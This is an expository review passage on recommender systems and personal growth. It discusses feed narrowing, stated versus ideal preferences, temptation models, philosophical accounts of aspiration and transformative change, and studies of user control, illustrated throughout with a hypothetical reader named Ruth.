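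The Gini coefficient also measures how evenly someone spreads her attention, rather than how many different things she pays attention to. Suppose a listener has played two artists ten times each, giving a coefficient of 0. She then plays two new artists twice each. Her coefficient rises to 0.33, which counts as a loss of variety, although she now listens to twice as many artists.

The simulations also tracked whether users became more alike. On Amazon, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases when users always followed recommendations instead of ignoring them. On Last.fm, the overlap changed much less, and one recommender slightly reduced it. The effect seems to depend on both the recommender's design and the catalogue. In the experiments on real platforms that Barlacchi and colleagues review, recommendations widened individuals' choices in some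 cases and narrowed them in others.

### What a stated interest would do to the loop

A hypothetical example shows how a stated interest might change the feedback loop between clicks and recommendations. Suppose Ruth's feed starts with equal amounts of gossip and running, she is twice as likely to click on a gossip item as on a running one, and each month's feed has the same mix as the previous month's clicks. The ratio of gossip to running then doubles every month. If she asks for history and the platform reserves a fifth of the feed for it, that share stays fixed whatever she clicks on.

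| | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only: gossip | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| Clicks only: running | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| With a history quota: gossip | 40% | 53% | 64% | 71% | 75% |
| With a history quota: running | 40% | 27% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| With a history quota: history | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Unlike an extra weight in the ranking formula, the quota keeps history in the feed regardless of what she clicks. She has not protected running, and it almost disappears in both versions.

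A stated interest can broaden a feed when it adds something that ranking by clicks would have left out. It would narrow the feed if the platform treated the user's list as complete and showed only the topics on it. In the study of 698 news readers described earlier, people's lists overlapped only modestly with what they read most, so showing only listed topics would have cut out many subjects they regularly read about, along with anything else they had not thought to mention. Whether stated interests narrow a feed may depend less on what people enter than on how the platform fills the rest of the feed.

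### Do people notice a narrower feed?

If people could tell that their feeds had narrowed, they could ask for more variety. *More of the Same?*, a 2025 news experiment by Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, found little sign that readers notice over a short period. Participants first looked through a feed of up to 30 recent articles from 15 news outlets and saved at least five. Two days later, 166 of them returned to a feed based on the articles they had saved. For about half of them, 70% of the articles were familiar, meaning that they scored highly on a mix of similarity to the saved articles and recency. For the rest, 30% were familiar and 70% were new to them.

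This system also ranked by behaviour. Participants had said which of 12 news topics they liked, but the ranking did not use those answers. Saving an article is more deliberate than pausing on one, though participants had to save five.

The first group said that 71% of the articles felt familiar, compared with 36% in the second group, so the two feeds did differ. Yet both groups rated the variety of their feeds at about 3.8 out of 5. They were also about equally satisfied with the articles they chose, and on average their interest in the 12 topics did not change significantly over the two days. This is possibly because a feed can resemble someone's past choices without being narrow. For example, a reader who saves articles on five different subjects will get a familiar feed that covers all five.

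The average number of articles clicked fell from 5.9 to 5.5 between the two phases in the familiar group, and from 5.8 to 4.1 in the other group. Kasangu and colleagues describe the difference between these falls as not significant, although its p-value of 0.045 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A platform that judged the two feeds by clicks would probably choose the familiar one, even though readers were no happier with it. Two days is far too short to show whether the familiar feed would eventually bore them.

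### Asking people how much variety they want

A platform could also let people directly choose how broad their feeds are. Sun and colleagues tried this on MovieLens. They first interviewed 17 members about pigeonholing, the feeling that recommendations are too narrow and too similar to what a person has already seen. Twelve of the 16 who discussed it said they had experienced it, but most of those who expressed an attitude were neutral about it. Narrow recommendations suited them when they wanted a short list of safe choices.

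The researchers then ran a six-week field experiment with 1,859 active members in late 2022. They grouped the site's films into 24 clusters by similarity. One group of members got an extra row of recommendations drawn from all 24 clusters. Another got a row with a slider from level 1, with films from about five clusters, to level 5, with films from all of them. A control group kept the existing page. This experiment relied on what members stated, unlike the simulations and the news experiment. MovieLens bases its recommendations mainly on ratings that members enter deliberately, and the slider let members state how much variety they wanted.

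Members whose past ratings covered a broad range of films adjusted the slider more often, but the slider had a larger effect on how members with a narrow range used the site. Narrow-range members with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month on average, compared with 5.7 for similar members in the control group. In the three months after the researchers removed the slider, they still looked at more film pages per visit (2.4 compared with 1.7). But the films they rated were no more varied than the control group's. They seem to have browsed more without watching a wider range of films, although ratings are an imperfect record of what people watch.

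Members whose tastes were already broad benefited less from the change. Among them, those with the slider added 0.69 films to their wish lists per visit, compared with 1.03 in the control group. Perhaps they already had as much variety as they wanted, and the re-ranking replaced films that suited them better. But the researchers compared many outcomes across six groups, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

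On average, members adjusted the slider less than once each. When the researchers later surveyed some of the members who had it, their average preferred level was about 3.2 out of 5, and it was almost the same for people with narrow and broad histories. If that reflects what they wanted, people do not generally ask for the narrowest feed available, even when their past choices have been narrow. But the slider started at level 3 in every new session, so some of them may have been naming the setting they were used to.

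## Are users better off when recommendations follow their ideal preferences?

A feed can give people what they ask for, or a wider range of it, without benefiting them. The most direct test is a 2023 experiment in which Khambatta and colleagues recommended to some people the article they were most drawn to, and to others the article they would ideally read. The second group clicked less and enjoyed the reading less, but felt better off.

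### Building the two recommenders

The researchers began with the training study described earlier, in which 898 people rated how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read 52 news articles. They also used sliders to show how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. The researchers then set aside ten of the articles with large gaps between the "actual" and "ideal" ratings to use as recommendations.

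For each of those ten, they trained one model to predict a person's actual score and another to predict her ideal score. Both models used only her "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles. Each was a random forest, which combines the guesses of many decision trees. One tree might check whether she gave a celebrity story more than 60 for "read now", then whether she gave a story about mortgages less than 30, and so on until it reaches a guess.

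The predicted scores were off by an average of about 25 points on the 100-point scale. The article with the highest predicted score was among a person's actual top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for an article picked at random.

For about half of the training participants, the two sets of models picked different articles. The table shows how those people had rated the two picks.

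| | Actual rating | Ideal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Article picked for actual preference | 56.5 | 50.3 |
| Article picked for ideal preference | 52.1 | 65.1 |

The second article scored about 4 points lower than the first on actual preference and about 15 points higher on ideal preference. The two were therefore fairly close in how much people actually wanted to read them. A platform with years of click data could probably find articles that people want to read much more, and giving those up might reduce clicks and enjoyment by more than the experiment suggests.

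### The main study

The main study recruited 6,488 new participants online. Each rated 42 posts with the "read now" and "save for later" sliders. Nobody asked them what they actually or ideally wanted. The models predicted this within moments, and each participant then saw one recommended article from the set of ten. In one of the three conditions, the control, the article was chosen at random. In the other two, it was the article with the highest predicted actual score or the one with the highest predicted ideal score.

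Participants first judged the recommendation and the company behind it. Next they chose between reading the recommended article and reading one the researchers would pick at random from the ten. The paper counts choosing the recommended article as a click. Whatever they chose, everyone then read the recommended article and answered more questions about it.

Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than the random one on every measure, so even people who got what they were drawn to felt better off than people who got a random article. To compare the two kinds, Khambatta and colleagues used only the 2,504 people for whom the models had picked two different articles. All measures except clicks and payment are averages on a seven-point scale.

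| Measure | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| *Before reading* | | |
| Recommendation is helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Recommendation would make me better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| *After reading* | | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
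| Reading it made me better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All these differences were statistically significant and in the directions the researchers had predicted when they preregistered the study. Their eleventh prediction was that people in the "actual" condition would be keener to read similar articles in future, but they found no such difference overall.

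The loss of enjoyment, at half a point, is smaller than the gain in feeling better off, at 0.71, but subtracting one from the other would assume that a point of enjoyment is worth the same as a point of benefit, and nothing in the data supports that. The question about time well spent is more useful because respondents can weigh enjoyment and benefit for themselves. The ideal recommendations scored 0.39 points higher on that question, which is probably the study's best evidence that people were better off overall.

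The gains for the company look weaker. Willingness to pay rose by 35 cents a month, but nobody had to pay, and almost half the people in a pilot study had said they would pay nothing. Intention to return rose by only 0.18.

### What if people can decline?

Only 40% of the people who got an ideal recommendation chose to read it, and the rest preferred a random article. On a real platform, they would have scrolled past the recommendation. Khambatta and colleagues had everyone read the recommended article anyway, because people who choose an article differ from those who don't, and comparing only the choosers could have distorted the results. The advantages of the ideal recommendation were about as large among the people who had turned it down as among those who had accepted it.

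That answers the worry about who reads the article, but not about how many people do. As a rough calculation, suppose that each condition has 100 people, that only those who chose the article read it, and that each point above 1 on the "better off" scale counts as one unit of benefit. The 52 readers in the "actual" condition would get 2.20 units each, or 114 in total, and the 40 readers in the "ideal" condition would get 2.91 each, or 116. If people who choose an article rate it 0.3 points higher than average in both conditions, the totals become 130 and 128, which reverses the order. Total enjoyment, counted as in the first calculation, would be 157 in the "actual" condition and 101 in the "ideal" condition.

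Ratings are too imprecise to support much of this arithmetic, which also leaves out what everyone else does with the time. Still, the benefit per reader seems just large enough to offset the loss of readers.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, treat this as the central problem for any system meant to benefit people. One of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later, but finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

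In the model, every item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. She chooses items by a weighted average of the two. When she rates an item afterwards, she gives enrichment more weight because she has had time to reflect. She can always take an outside option, such as another app. The numbers below are invented. A user named Ruth gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 when choosing and 0.7 when rating.

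| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull when choosing | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long essay on the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Ten-minute story of one siege | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Divorce clip | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 | n/a |

If the platform recommends only the essay, Ruth leaves for the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it shows her the essay and the clip together, she watches the clip and gets 2. She would choose the siege story over both the clip and the other app, so recommending it gets her 6, even though reading the essay would be better for her. Her ratings put the siege story slightly ahead of the essay because they partly reflect how tempting the story is, so a platform that treated them as a pure measure of enrichment would get the order wrong.

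The best recommendation also depends on what Ruth would otherwise be doing. Suppose she would otherwise read a history book by her bed, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2. The book's pull is 4.8, so the siege story would draw her away from it, even though the book is better for her. The platform would serve her best by recommending nothing, or only the essay, which she would ignore.

Anwar and colleagues prove that if the platform knows all these values and how likely each outside option is, it should recommend whatever gives the highest expected enrichment in the current round. In simulations and on film ratings from MovieLens, their method did better than recommending by enrichment alone. They did not test it on live users. They think it suits Netflix or YouTube better than a social media feed, where users take in most posts just by scrolling past them.

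On this model, the Khambatta experiment measured the enrichment of what the system recommended, but a platform would need to know the enrichment of what people go on to consume. The gap between the two could depend on the setting, and might be small for someone on a long flight but large for someone using a phone late in the evening.

### Do people only think that worthy reading is good for them?

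Someone who has just read an article with personal finance tips may report that it made her better off because she believes such articles do. This would bias the comparison in favor of recommendations based on ideal preferences in particular, unlike the general faults of survey answers.

Some features of the design make it less likely that participants were answering to look good. In the main study, they never saw the words "actually" and "ideally", and each saw only one recommendation, so they had no obvious way to work out which answers would make them look good. They also did not act as if they wanted to impress. Most of those with an ideal recommendation declined to read it, and afterwards they rated it lower for enjoyment.

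None of this rules out a sincere but mistaken belief that the ideal recommendations were beneficial, and two of the results are consistent with such a belief. Before reading, people were asked whether the recommendation would make them better off, and the ideal recommendations led by 0.69. After reading, they were asked whether it had, and the lead was 0.71, so reading the articles hardly changed it. People may have forecast the benefit accurately, or they may have decided from the headline what kind of article it was and rated it as they usually rate that kind.

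The other result comes from the training study, in which Khambatta and colleagues compared each person's personalized pick with the single article that had the highest average score across everyone. Personalizing raised actual ratings by 6.6 points but ideal ratings by only 3.2, from 65.1 to 68.3, so giving everyone the same article would have achieved most of that ideal score. People's ideals about what to read may therefore be more alike than their actual preferences, as one would expect if many of them share a view of what a sensible person reads. The models may also just have been worse at distinguishing one person's ideals from another's. The small gain fits poorly with the paper's claim that the system served each person's unique ideals.

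An ideal can be a person's own even if others share it, and most people probably would gain from knowing more about their finances. But the experiment measured only whether people felt better off straight after reading, not whether they were. To find that out, the researchers could have asked what people remembered a week later, or whether anyone had moved their savings.

### From an ideal article to an endorsed character

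Khambatta and colleagues conclude that people could benefit from recommendations that fit "who they ideally want to be". Their data are narrower than that conclusion, because the models learned from stated preferences about particular articles. As with Ruth's mortgage guide, someone can want to read an article without wanting to become a different kind of reader.

A single rating also doesn't measure commitment. Brown suggests that authenticity depends partly on consistency over time, since a person who decided every week to become someone new would not seem authentic. If Ruth gives a high ideal score to history in March, opera in April and gardening in May, a system could match every rating without helping her become anything in particular. The system would have to ask more than once to distinguish a passing ideal from a settled one.

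One finding suggests that ideal recommendations may affect taste. Among people who had not chosen the article, those who read an ideal recommendation were more likely than those who read an actual one to say they would read similar articles in future, by 0.27 points. There was no such difference among people who had chosen it. Ruth might likewise find that she minds reading about the Thirty Years' War less than she expected. But the researchers had not predicted this result, the contrast between the two groups was only just at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050), and people who say they would read similar articles may not make a habit of it.

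### Later tests

The studies from 2025 and 2026 extend parts of the experiment, but none repeats it. Some move from a single article to a whole feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model interviews people about the feed they want, suggesting refinements and awkward cases they might not have considered. Participants preferred the feed from the interview to a baseline in 48% of comparisons, preferred the baseline in 29% and were neutral in 23%. They also wanted more of the posts in the interview feed. A stripped-down version did no better than the baseline, so the benefit seems to come from helping people think about what they want and not just from letting them type it. Participants whose first description left out their particular tastes liked the result most.

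That is a better way of asking than a slider, and *Compass* (2026) goes further by collecting users' reflections inside the feed instead of on separate settings screens. Both deal with what people want to see, which is a different question from whether a feed leaves them better off. In the 2023 experiment, enjoyment and benefit diverged.

A live test suggests that a platform can ask users how satisfied they are, and use the answers in ranking, without losing engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports on a short-video platform that trained its ranking partly on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of the main traffic, watch time, time in the app and questionnaire satisfaction all rose. The contrast with the drop from 52% to 40% is probably because satisfaction with a video includes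 having enjoyed it. A system that ranks by satisfaction can therefore keep entertaining videos and drop those that only grab attention, whereas one that ranks by ideals has to leave out some things that people like.

The drop in clicks might also shrink with time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that an effect seen early in an experiment usually keeps the same direction. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But they named changes to content quality as one exception. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison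 group. Facebook did roughly the reverse, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for things like clickbait. Those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

If ideal recommendations resemble these quality changes, a platform that judged them after a week would be too pessimistic. But both companies measured use, and people might come back more often either because the service had become good for them or because it had become better at retaining them.

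*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, which measured people's well-being as well as their use. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, 9,386 people installed a browser extension that gave them either the ordinary ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, which promoted things like compassionate posts, posts that appeal to both parties, and reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties but had no detectable effect on well-being. They also slightly worsened people's reported experience on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

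The version that added reliable news came closest to giving users a steady supply of worthwhile reading. News made up as much as 15% of those feeds, on topics matched to each user. The users' reported experience fell by 0.068 standard deviations, and they did not do significantly better on questions about the news. This is a reason to doubt that the benefit of reading one good article builds up over months. However, the study did not test ideal preferences, because the researchers and a panel of judges chose what to promote. Users might have reacted differently if they had asked for more news. The extension also worked only on desktop computers.

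None of these studies measured whether following people's own ideals changes them or benefits them in a lasting way. The 2023 experiment ended minutes after the reading, the questionnaire test lasted a week, and the six-month trial followed other people's ideals. More broadly, *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025), written by a team setting up a news recommender, found little or no published work on how users' experience of recommender systems develops over time. It also found no guidance on how long a change to a recommender takes to have its effect, or how long the effect lasts once the change ends.

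## Can recommendations help people become who they want to be?

To help Ruth become a patient reader of history, a recommender would need a description of the reader she hopes to be. She can give one, but she has to do so before she has become that reader. Two philosophers have given different reasons to think that such a description will leave something out.

### Wanting what you don't yet understand

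In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard studies people who are trying to acquire a value, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student can't properly explain what is good about the music, since that is what she hopes to find out. Callard contrasts her with an ambitious person, who pursues something whose worth he already understands, such as money. The student still needs a reason to attend each week, and Callard calls hers a proleptic reason. It draws on something she already cares about, perhaps admiration for the teacher, and stands in for a better reason that she expects to grasp later.

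Ruth might start reading about a siege because sieges are exciting. If she is aspiring in Callard's sense, she suspects that history has more to offer than excitement, and would be disappointed if she never found it. A platform might correctly infer that her interest in sieges drew her in, but then recommend many more accounts of sieges.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices about experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned any other way. Some of these experiences also change what she cares about most. Having a first child may do both. Beforehand, a woman cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change the preferences she based her decision on. Paul argues that she therefore can't choose in the usual way, by working out how much she would value each outcome. She could instead ask whether she wants to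 discover who she would become.

A new reading habit is a much milder case than parenthood, because Ruth can try history for a month and give it up. Callard also objects to treating these changes as single choices, because people usually grow into a value gradually and learn about it along the way. A platform could allow for this by asking Ruth again every few months.

Even so, a user's listed interests and present ideals don't fully specify how she will grow. When Ruth picks "history" from a menu, her choice doesn't show what she will eventually look for in it. Her ideal rating of a particular essay is more informative, but she bases it on what she understands today, and may give the top score to whatever looks most serious. Her answers are better evidence of the direction she wants to take than of where she will want to end up.

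Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), replies that people can still choose rationally. If a person doesn't know what an experience would be like, she can treat this as ordinary uncertainty and look at how it went for people like her. If her values may change, she can give a weight to the values of each of her past, present and future selves. The numbers below are invented and leave out Ruth's past selves.

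| Outcome | Value to Ruth now | Value to Ruth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her present feed | 5 | 6 |
| She switches to history and comes to love it | 6 | 9 |
| She switches to history and never takes to it | 2 | 2 |

Suppose 70% of people like Ruth come to love history. If her present and future selves count equally, keeping the feed scores 5.5 and switching scores 5.85. If only her present self counts, keeping the feed scores 5 and switching scores 4.8. She should switch if her present self gets less than about 82% of the weight.

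A platform with millions of users can estimate that 70% better than any friend could. However, its logs would record how many people kept clicking on history, and some of them may not have been glad they did. It is also hard to distinguish growth from drift with this method. Suppose two more years of gossip would make Ruth so fond of it that her future self would value the present feed at 9. Keeping the feed would then score 7, against 5.85 for changing it. Ruth could give that future self a low weight, but the calculation doesn't determine whether she should.

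### Recommenders for self-actualization

Computer scientists have proposed recommenders for personal development since at least 2009. In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) argued that recommenders already influence moral development, because the books people read and the friends they make shape their character. They hoped that recommenders would become "eudaemonic systems", which would combine data on every part of a person's life and guide her towards whatever suited her nature. The most ambitious version would meet a need before she felt it, and she would trust the algorithm to choose what was best for her. The perfect life would then be "not an aspiration, but a well-computed path". Callard would presumably see this as a loss, since the student in the music class is supposed to work at coming to value the music.

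In their 2016 paper *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization*, Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson gave users a more active role. Self-actualization is the psychological term for realizing one's full potential. According to *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024), the three researchers proposed helping users develop, explore and understand their own tastes, and supporting their decisions instead of deciding for them. Stray and colleagues, who include personal growth in their list of values, quote the researchers' hope that people would feel they had "selected the right path" and not merely the easiest option.

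The proposal's most distinctive feature is a set of lists alongside the usual "top-N", the items with the highest predicted ratings. These lists would show items the system predicts the user will hate, items it has too little information to make a prediction about, items few people have tried, and items that divide opinion. *Beyond the top-N* (2018) discusses algorithms for generating four such lists. They give the user something to disagree with. If Ruth found a documentary about the Peace of Westphalia among the films she was predicted to hate, she could correct the prediction, and she might also notice that it bothered her.

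*Testing a recommender system for self-actualization* (2018) set out a plan for trying the approach on users, but had no results to report. A later group, Guesmi, Siepmann and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the EDUSS Framework for Self-Actualization Based on Transparent User Models*, built a working tool for academic researchers. It infers a researcher's interests from her publications, shows her how it did so, and lets her edit the result. It has separate pages for nearby interests and for more distant ones:

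- For a nearby interest, the tool takes the Wikipedia article on something she already studies and suggests the three topics that the article links to most often.
- For a distant one, it looks up the categories that Wikipedia puts the article in, and suggests three random pages from each.

Guesmi and colleagues found it hard to decide which topics were different enough to be new but close enough to be relevant. Any recommender meant to help people grow will probably have the same difficulty, and choosing a random page from the right category is a rather crude solution. After ten researchers tried the tool while thinking aloud, Guesmi and colleagues concluded that it helped the participants reach self-actualization goals "to a certain extent".

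Such systems also face the problem Ekstrand and Willemsen raised, that a person's past behaviour is a poor guide to what would help her change. A platform might do better by studying people who used to behave like Ruth and now read long history books, if it could find enough of them.

### Six weeks with a new genre

A study of music listeners offers some direct evidence on whether a recommender can move people towards a taste they have chosen to explore. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) asked Spotify users to pick a new genre they were curious about and explore it in four sessions over six weeks. Of the participants, 338 completed at least two sessions and 251 completed all four. The menu listed 13 genres, with those furthest from the person's current taste at the top. This ordering was a nudge, a change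 in how options appear that makes some choices more likely. People mostly chose from the upper half of the list, and classical was the most popular choice.

Each person then received a playlist from the chosen genre. The researchers scored every track with this formula:

Score = w × personalized + (1 − w) × representative

The personalized part measures how closely a track resembles the listener's most-played songs in energy, mood, danceability and how acoustic it sounds. The representative part measures how closely it resembles typical tracks of the genre. Suppose a fan of dance music chooses classical. A fast, percussive piece might score 0.9 on the first part and 0.3 on the second, while a slow string quartet might score 0.4 and 0.9. The percussive piece scores higher overall if w is 0.8 (0.78 to 0.50), and the quartet scores higher if w is 0.2 (0.80 to 0.42).

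The researchers tested a second nudge by randomly giving people a first playlist with w set to either 0.8 or 0.2. From the second session on, participants could adjust w with a slider. Showing some of them a chart of their previous positions did not keep them closer to those positions.

People who had started with the representative playlist set their sliders slightly further from their own tastes in the second session. The effect faded after that, and on average people settled near the middle. Those who had picked a distant genre also found the representative playlist the more satisfying of the two. Perhaps people who want to learn about classical music would rather hear typical examples than the pieces most like dance music, even though those pieces might seem a gentler start for a newcomer.

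After six weeks, the researchers checked whether people's most-played tracks on Spotify had moved towards the chosen genre. The average distance from the genre had fallen by 0.034, a small but statistically significant change on a measure where starting distances ran from about 0 to 1. The drop was larger for people whose first playlist had been representative, even though that playlist no longer affected where they set the slider.

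Liang and Willemsen warn that they can't tell whether their tool caused the overall movement, because they had no comparison group of people who chose a genre but didn't use the tool. Participants also tended to pick genres far from what they were then playing, so ordinary fluctuations in their listening would probably have brought some of them closer anyway.

The difference between the two first playlists is better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. It suggests that the recommendations affected what people played. But participants had agreed to listen to the playlists, and those plays alone may have been enough to change their top tracks. Daily Spotify users' listening shifted less, as one would expect if their other plays diluted the effect. Interest in the playlists also declined: 86% of people played the first one more than once, compared with 55% for the third.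 People's listening shifted a little, but the data don't show whether they came to like the new genre or were just playing the playlists as they had agreed to.

### Goals, surprises and companions

A goal can also affect what people intend to read. In *Reading News with a Purpose*, Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019) gave 58 Americans two goals in random order and asked them to choose three news topics to explore for each goal. "Broaden your Horizons" meant building a wider perspective on issues that mattered to them, and "Discover the Unexplored" meant trying topics that might become new interests. Participants chose from a chart showing which topics were familiar and how closely the topics were related.

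People chose less familiar topics when the goal was to discover the unexplored. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with average familiarity scores of 1.00 and 1.01, and the chosen topics' similarity to past reading did not differ significantly between the two goals. The past reading came from users of a Dutch financial newspaper rather than from the participants, who each picked whichever of four profiles seemed the best match. The participants also didn't set their own goals. The study measured only what they intended to read, and people don't always follow through on such intentions, as with Ruth, who has long intended to read history but hasn't got through many essays.

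A user study of LuckyFind, a health-news recommender that looks for surprising but relevant articles, reported that more than half of users changed their preferences. These changes included discovering new areas, becoming more attached to existing interests and dropping unwanted ones, so the combined figure doesn't show how many people developed in a direction they had hoped for.

*Beyond Serendipity* (2026) starts from the premise that people may not understand or appreciate unfamiliar items just because a system shows them. In its experiment, people exchanged music recommendations with an AI agent. When the agent had an explicit profile, which made it seem more like a separate character, users felt that their interests had expanded more and that the activity was more worthwhile than with a baseline agent. This exchange is closer to how people often pick up a taste, by talking to someone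 who already has it. But users' feeling that their interests had expanded is weaker evidence of a change in taste than if they were still playing the music a year later.

### A taste, a skill or a character

Ruth's wish to become a patient reader of history combines several changes, which would need different kinds of evidence.

| Change | What it would look like in Ruth | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
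| Taste | She looks forward to the essay | What she chooses freely, and whether she enjoys it |
| Skill | She can follow a 40-page chapter and remember who was fighting whom | A test before and after |
| Character | She stays with difficult books, even when she is tired | Her conduct over years, on and off the app |

The music study measured something close to taste, while *Beyond Serendipity* and LuckyFind asked about changes in interests or preferences. None of these results shows that users became more skilled or changed in character, and we can't infer either from a change in taste. Ruth might come to love one-minute siege videos without getting any better at reading a book. She might also learn to read difficult history for an exam and then never read another history book.

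Recommenders in education, which choose courses, exercises and reading for students, usually aim to build skill. Jannach and colleagues describe two opposite strategies. A system can suggest material that the student will probably like and master, or look for gaps in her knowledge and suggest material to fill them. They warn that a system that recommends only courses in which she is expected to get a good grade may end up recommending easy ones. Harder courses might do more for her development. Similarly, the most useful essay in Ruth's feed might be one that she struggles with and rates badly.

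Some recommenders for other purposes also consider users' ability. Jannach and colleagues cite a system that matches advice on managing blood pressure to what the patient can do, and another that suggests training plans and pacing for amateur marathon runners. The tests of the running system mostly used existing data instead of following people who took its advice. Jannach and colleagues note that education researchers usually have to follow students over time to find out whether a system has improved their learning.

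Character would probably take even longer to measure, and much of the evidence would be outside the platform. If Ruth became a more patient reader, she might spend her evenings reading a library book. The platform's data would show only that she had stopped opening the app, which would also happen if she had lost interest in history.

### What people can learn from their feeds

So far, Ruth has known roughly what she wants to become. Brown argues that recommendations can also help people work out what they want to become. His account of authenticity includes self-understanding as well as volitional alignment, because people can't follow the desires they endorse without knowing what those desires are. Other people can often help them find out. In one of Brown's examples, a proud and brash young man wants to be an oncologist, and his mother asks how he would feel about breaking bad news to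 patients several times a month.

Brown thinks that a feed can raise similar questions. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown also imagines Hao, a man who has been with his wife since his early twenties and whose bisexuality has faded into the background. He notices how much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his online behavior must resemble theirs, and starts wanting to explore that side of himself. Friends and relatives know only part of a person, and what she does online may reveal things she hasn't told them.

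The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to this kind of reliance on algorithms in a 2024 paper, "Listening to Algorithms". As Brown reports the argument, Doyle's main example is the Amazon Halo, a health band that predicted its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. It would be strange for her to cite the band as her reason for saying she was angry. The band's prediction is actuarial: it applies a generalization about a group to one of its members, as an insurer does when setting premiums for young drivers. Doyle argues that what a person believes, wants and intends is up to her, and that if she relies on an algorithm to determine these things, she is no longer making up her own mind. He compares this to a court that treats someone as guilty because of the group he belongs to.

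Brown first replies that House and Hao did not defer to their feeds but used them to raise questions that no recommender could answer for them, such as whether to explore their sexuality. Doyle's argument applies only to pure deference, in which someone accepts the output without weighing it against other evidence. Brown also defends actuarial reasoning about oneself, citing Pettigrew. Someone deciding whether to have a child can sensibly ask how parenthood has turned out for people with similar lives and personalities.

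The first reply shows that the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to, since Doyle's argument doesn't cover what House and Hao did. The second reply works better for some questions than for others. Statistics about similar readers could help Ruth predict whether she would enjoy long history books, but they can't settle whether she endorses wanting to read them, because that is partly for her to decide. If the platform told her that most people like her go back to gossip within a month, she could treat this as useful information about her chances and still try.

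People may also draw the wrong conclusion about themselves from a feed. Brown imagines Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed contains a lot of material for conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she must be behaving like one. She responds by spending more time with progressive friends and limiting contact with her relatives. But the system may have recommended the material because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, in which case she is trying to overcome a conservative side she doesn't have.

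Brown's remedy is for recommenders to explain their recommendations. If Farah were told that "users like you" engaged with a post, she would also need to know whether "like you" meant people who behave as she does or people who live nearby, and how much each factor counted. Instagram's "From Running" label only partly meets this standard, because it names an inferred interest but not the evidence for it. Brown acknowledges that the most sophisticated recommenders are still very hard to explain.

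### Control and discovery

Brown also recognizes that giving people more control over their feeds should help them act on the desires they already endorse, but could make them less likely to encounter anything that leads them to revise those desires. House probably wouldn't have requested sapphic playlists before the recommendations made her wonder about herself, so if Spotify had asked her what she wanted before suggesting anything, she might not have come across them.

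He thinks careful design can reduce the risk. If a user asks for ten random cooking articles from *The New York Times* every day, the system can provide them without comparing her to anyone, so she learns nothing about whom she resembles. But it could also offer to describe other readers who enjoy the same articles. Or it could tell her that she often engages with content popular among a certain group, and ask whether she would like more. She would then control her feed and still see how the system had classified her.

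These suggestions depend on the feed containing some things the user didn't request, because otherwise the system has little chance of noticing an unexpected pattern. Suppose Ruth asks only for history. She might become the reader she described but never discover that she would have been more absorbed by the church music Heinrich Schütz wrote during the Thirty Years' War. She has no reason to ask for this music, and the platform has no clicks that would lead it to suggest it. If one item in ten came from outside her requests, she would have some chance of hearing it while still getting mostly history.

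## What do studies of user autonomy show?

People mean several things by autonomy, and studies have measured at least three of them: whether people feel in control, whether they can act on their own plans, and whether they can change course, for instance by dropping one interest and taking up another. A feature can improve one of these without improving the others, so giving a user more control over her feed does not necessarily make her more autonomous. If Ruth sets a limit that locks her out of the app at ten o'clock, she may feel thwarted when it takes effect, although she is doing exactly what she planned. A dozen sliders for adjusting her feed may make her feel in control even if it still shows her mostly gossip when she wanted something else.

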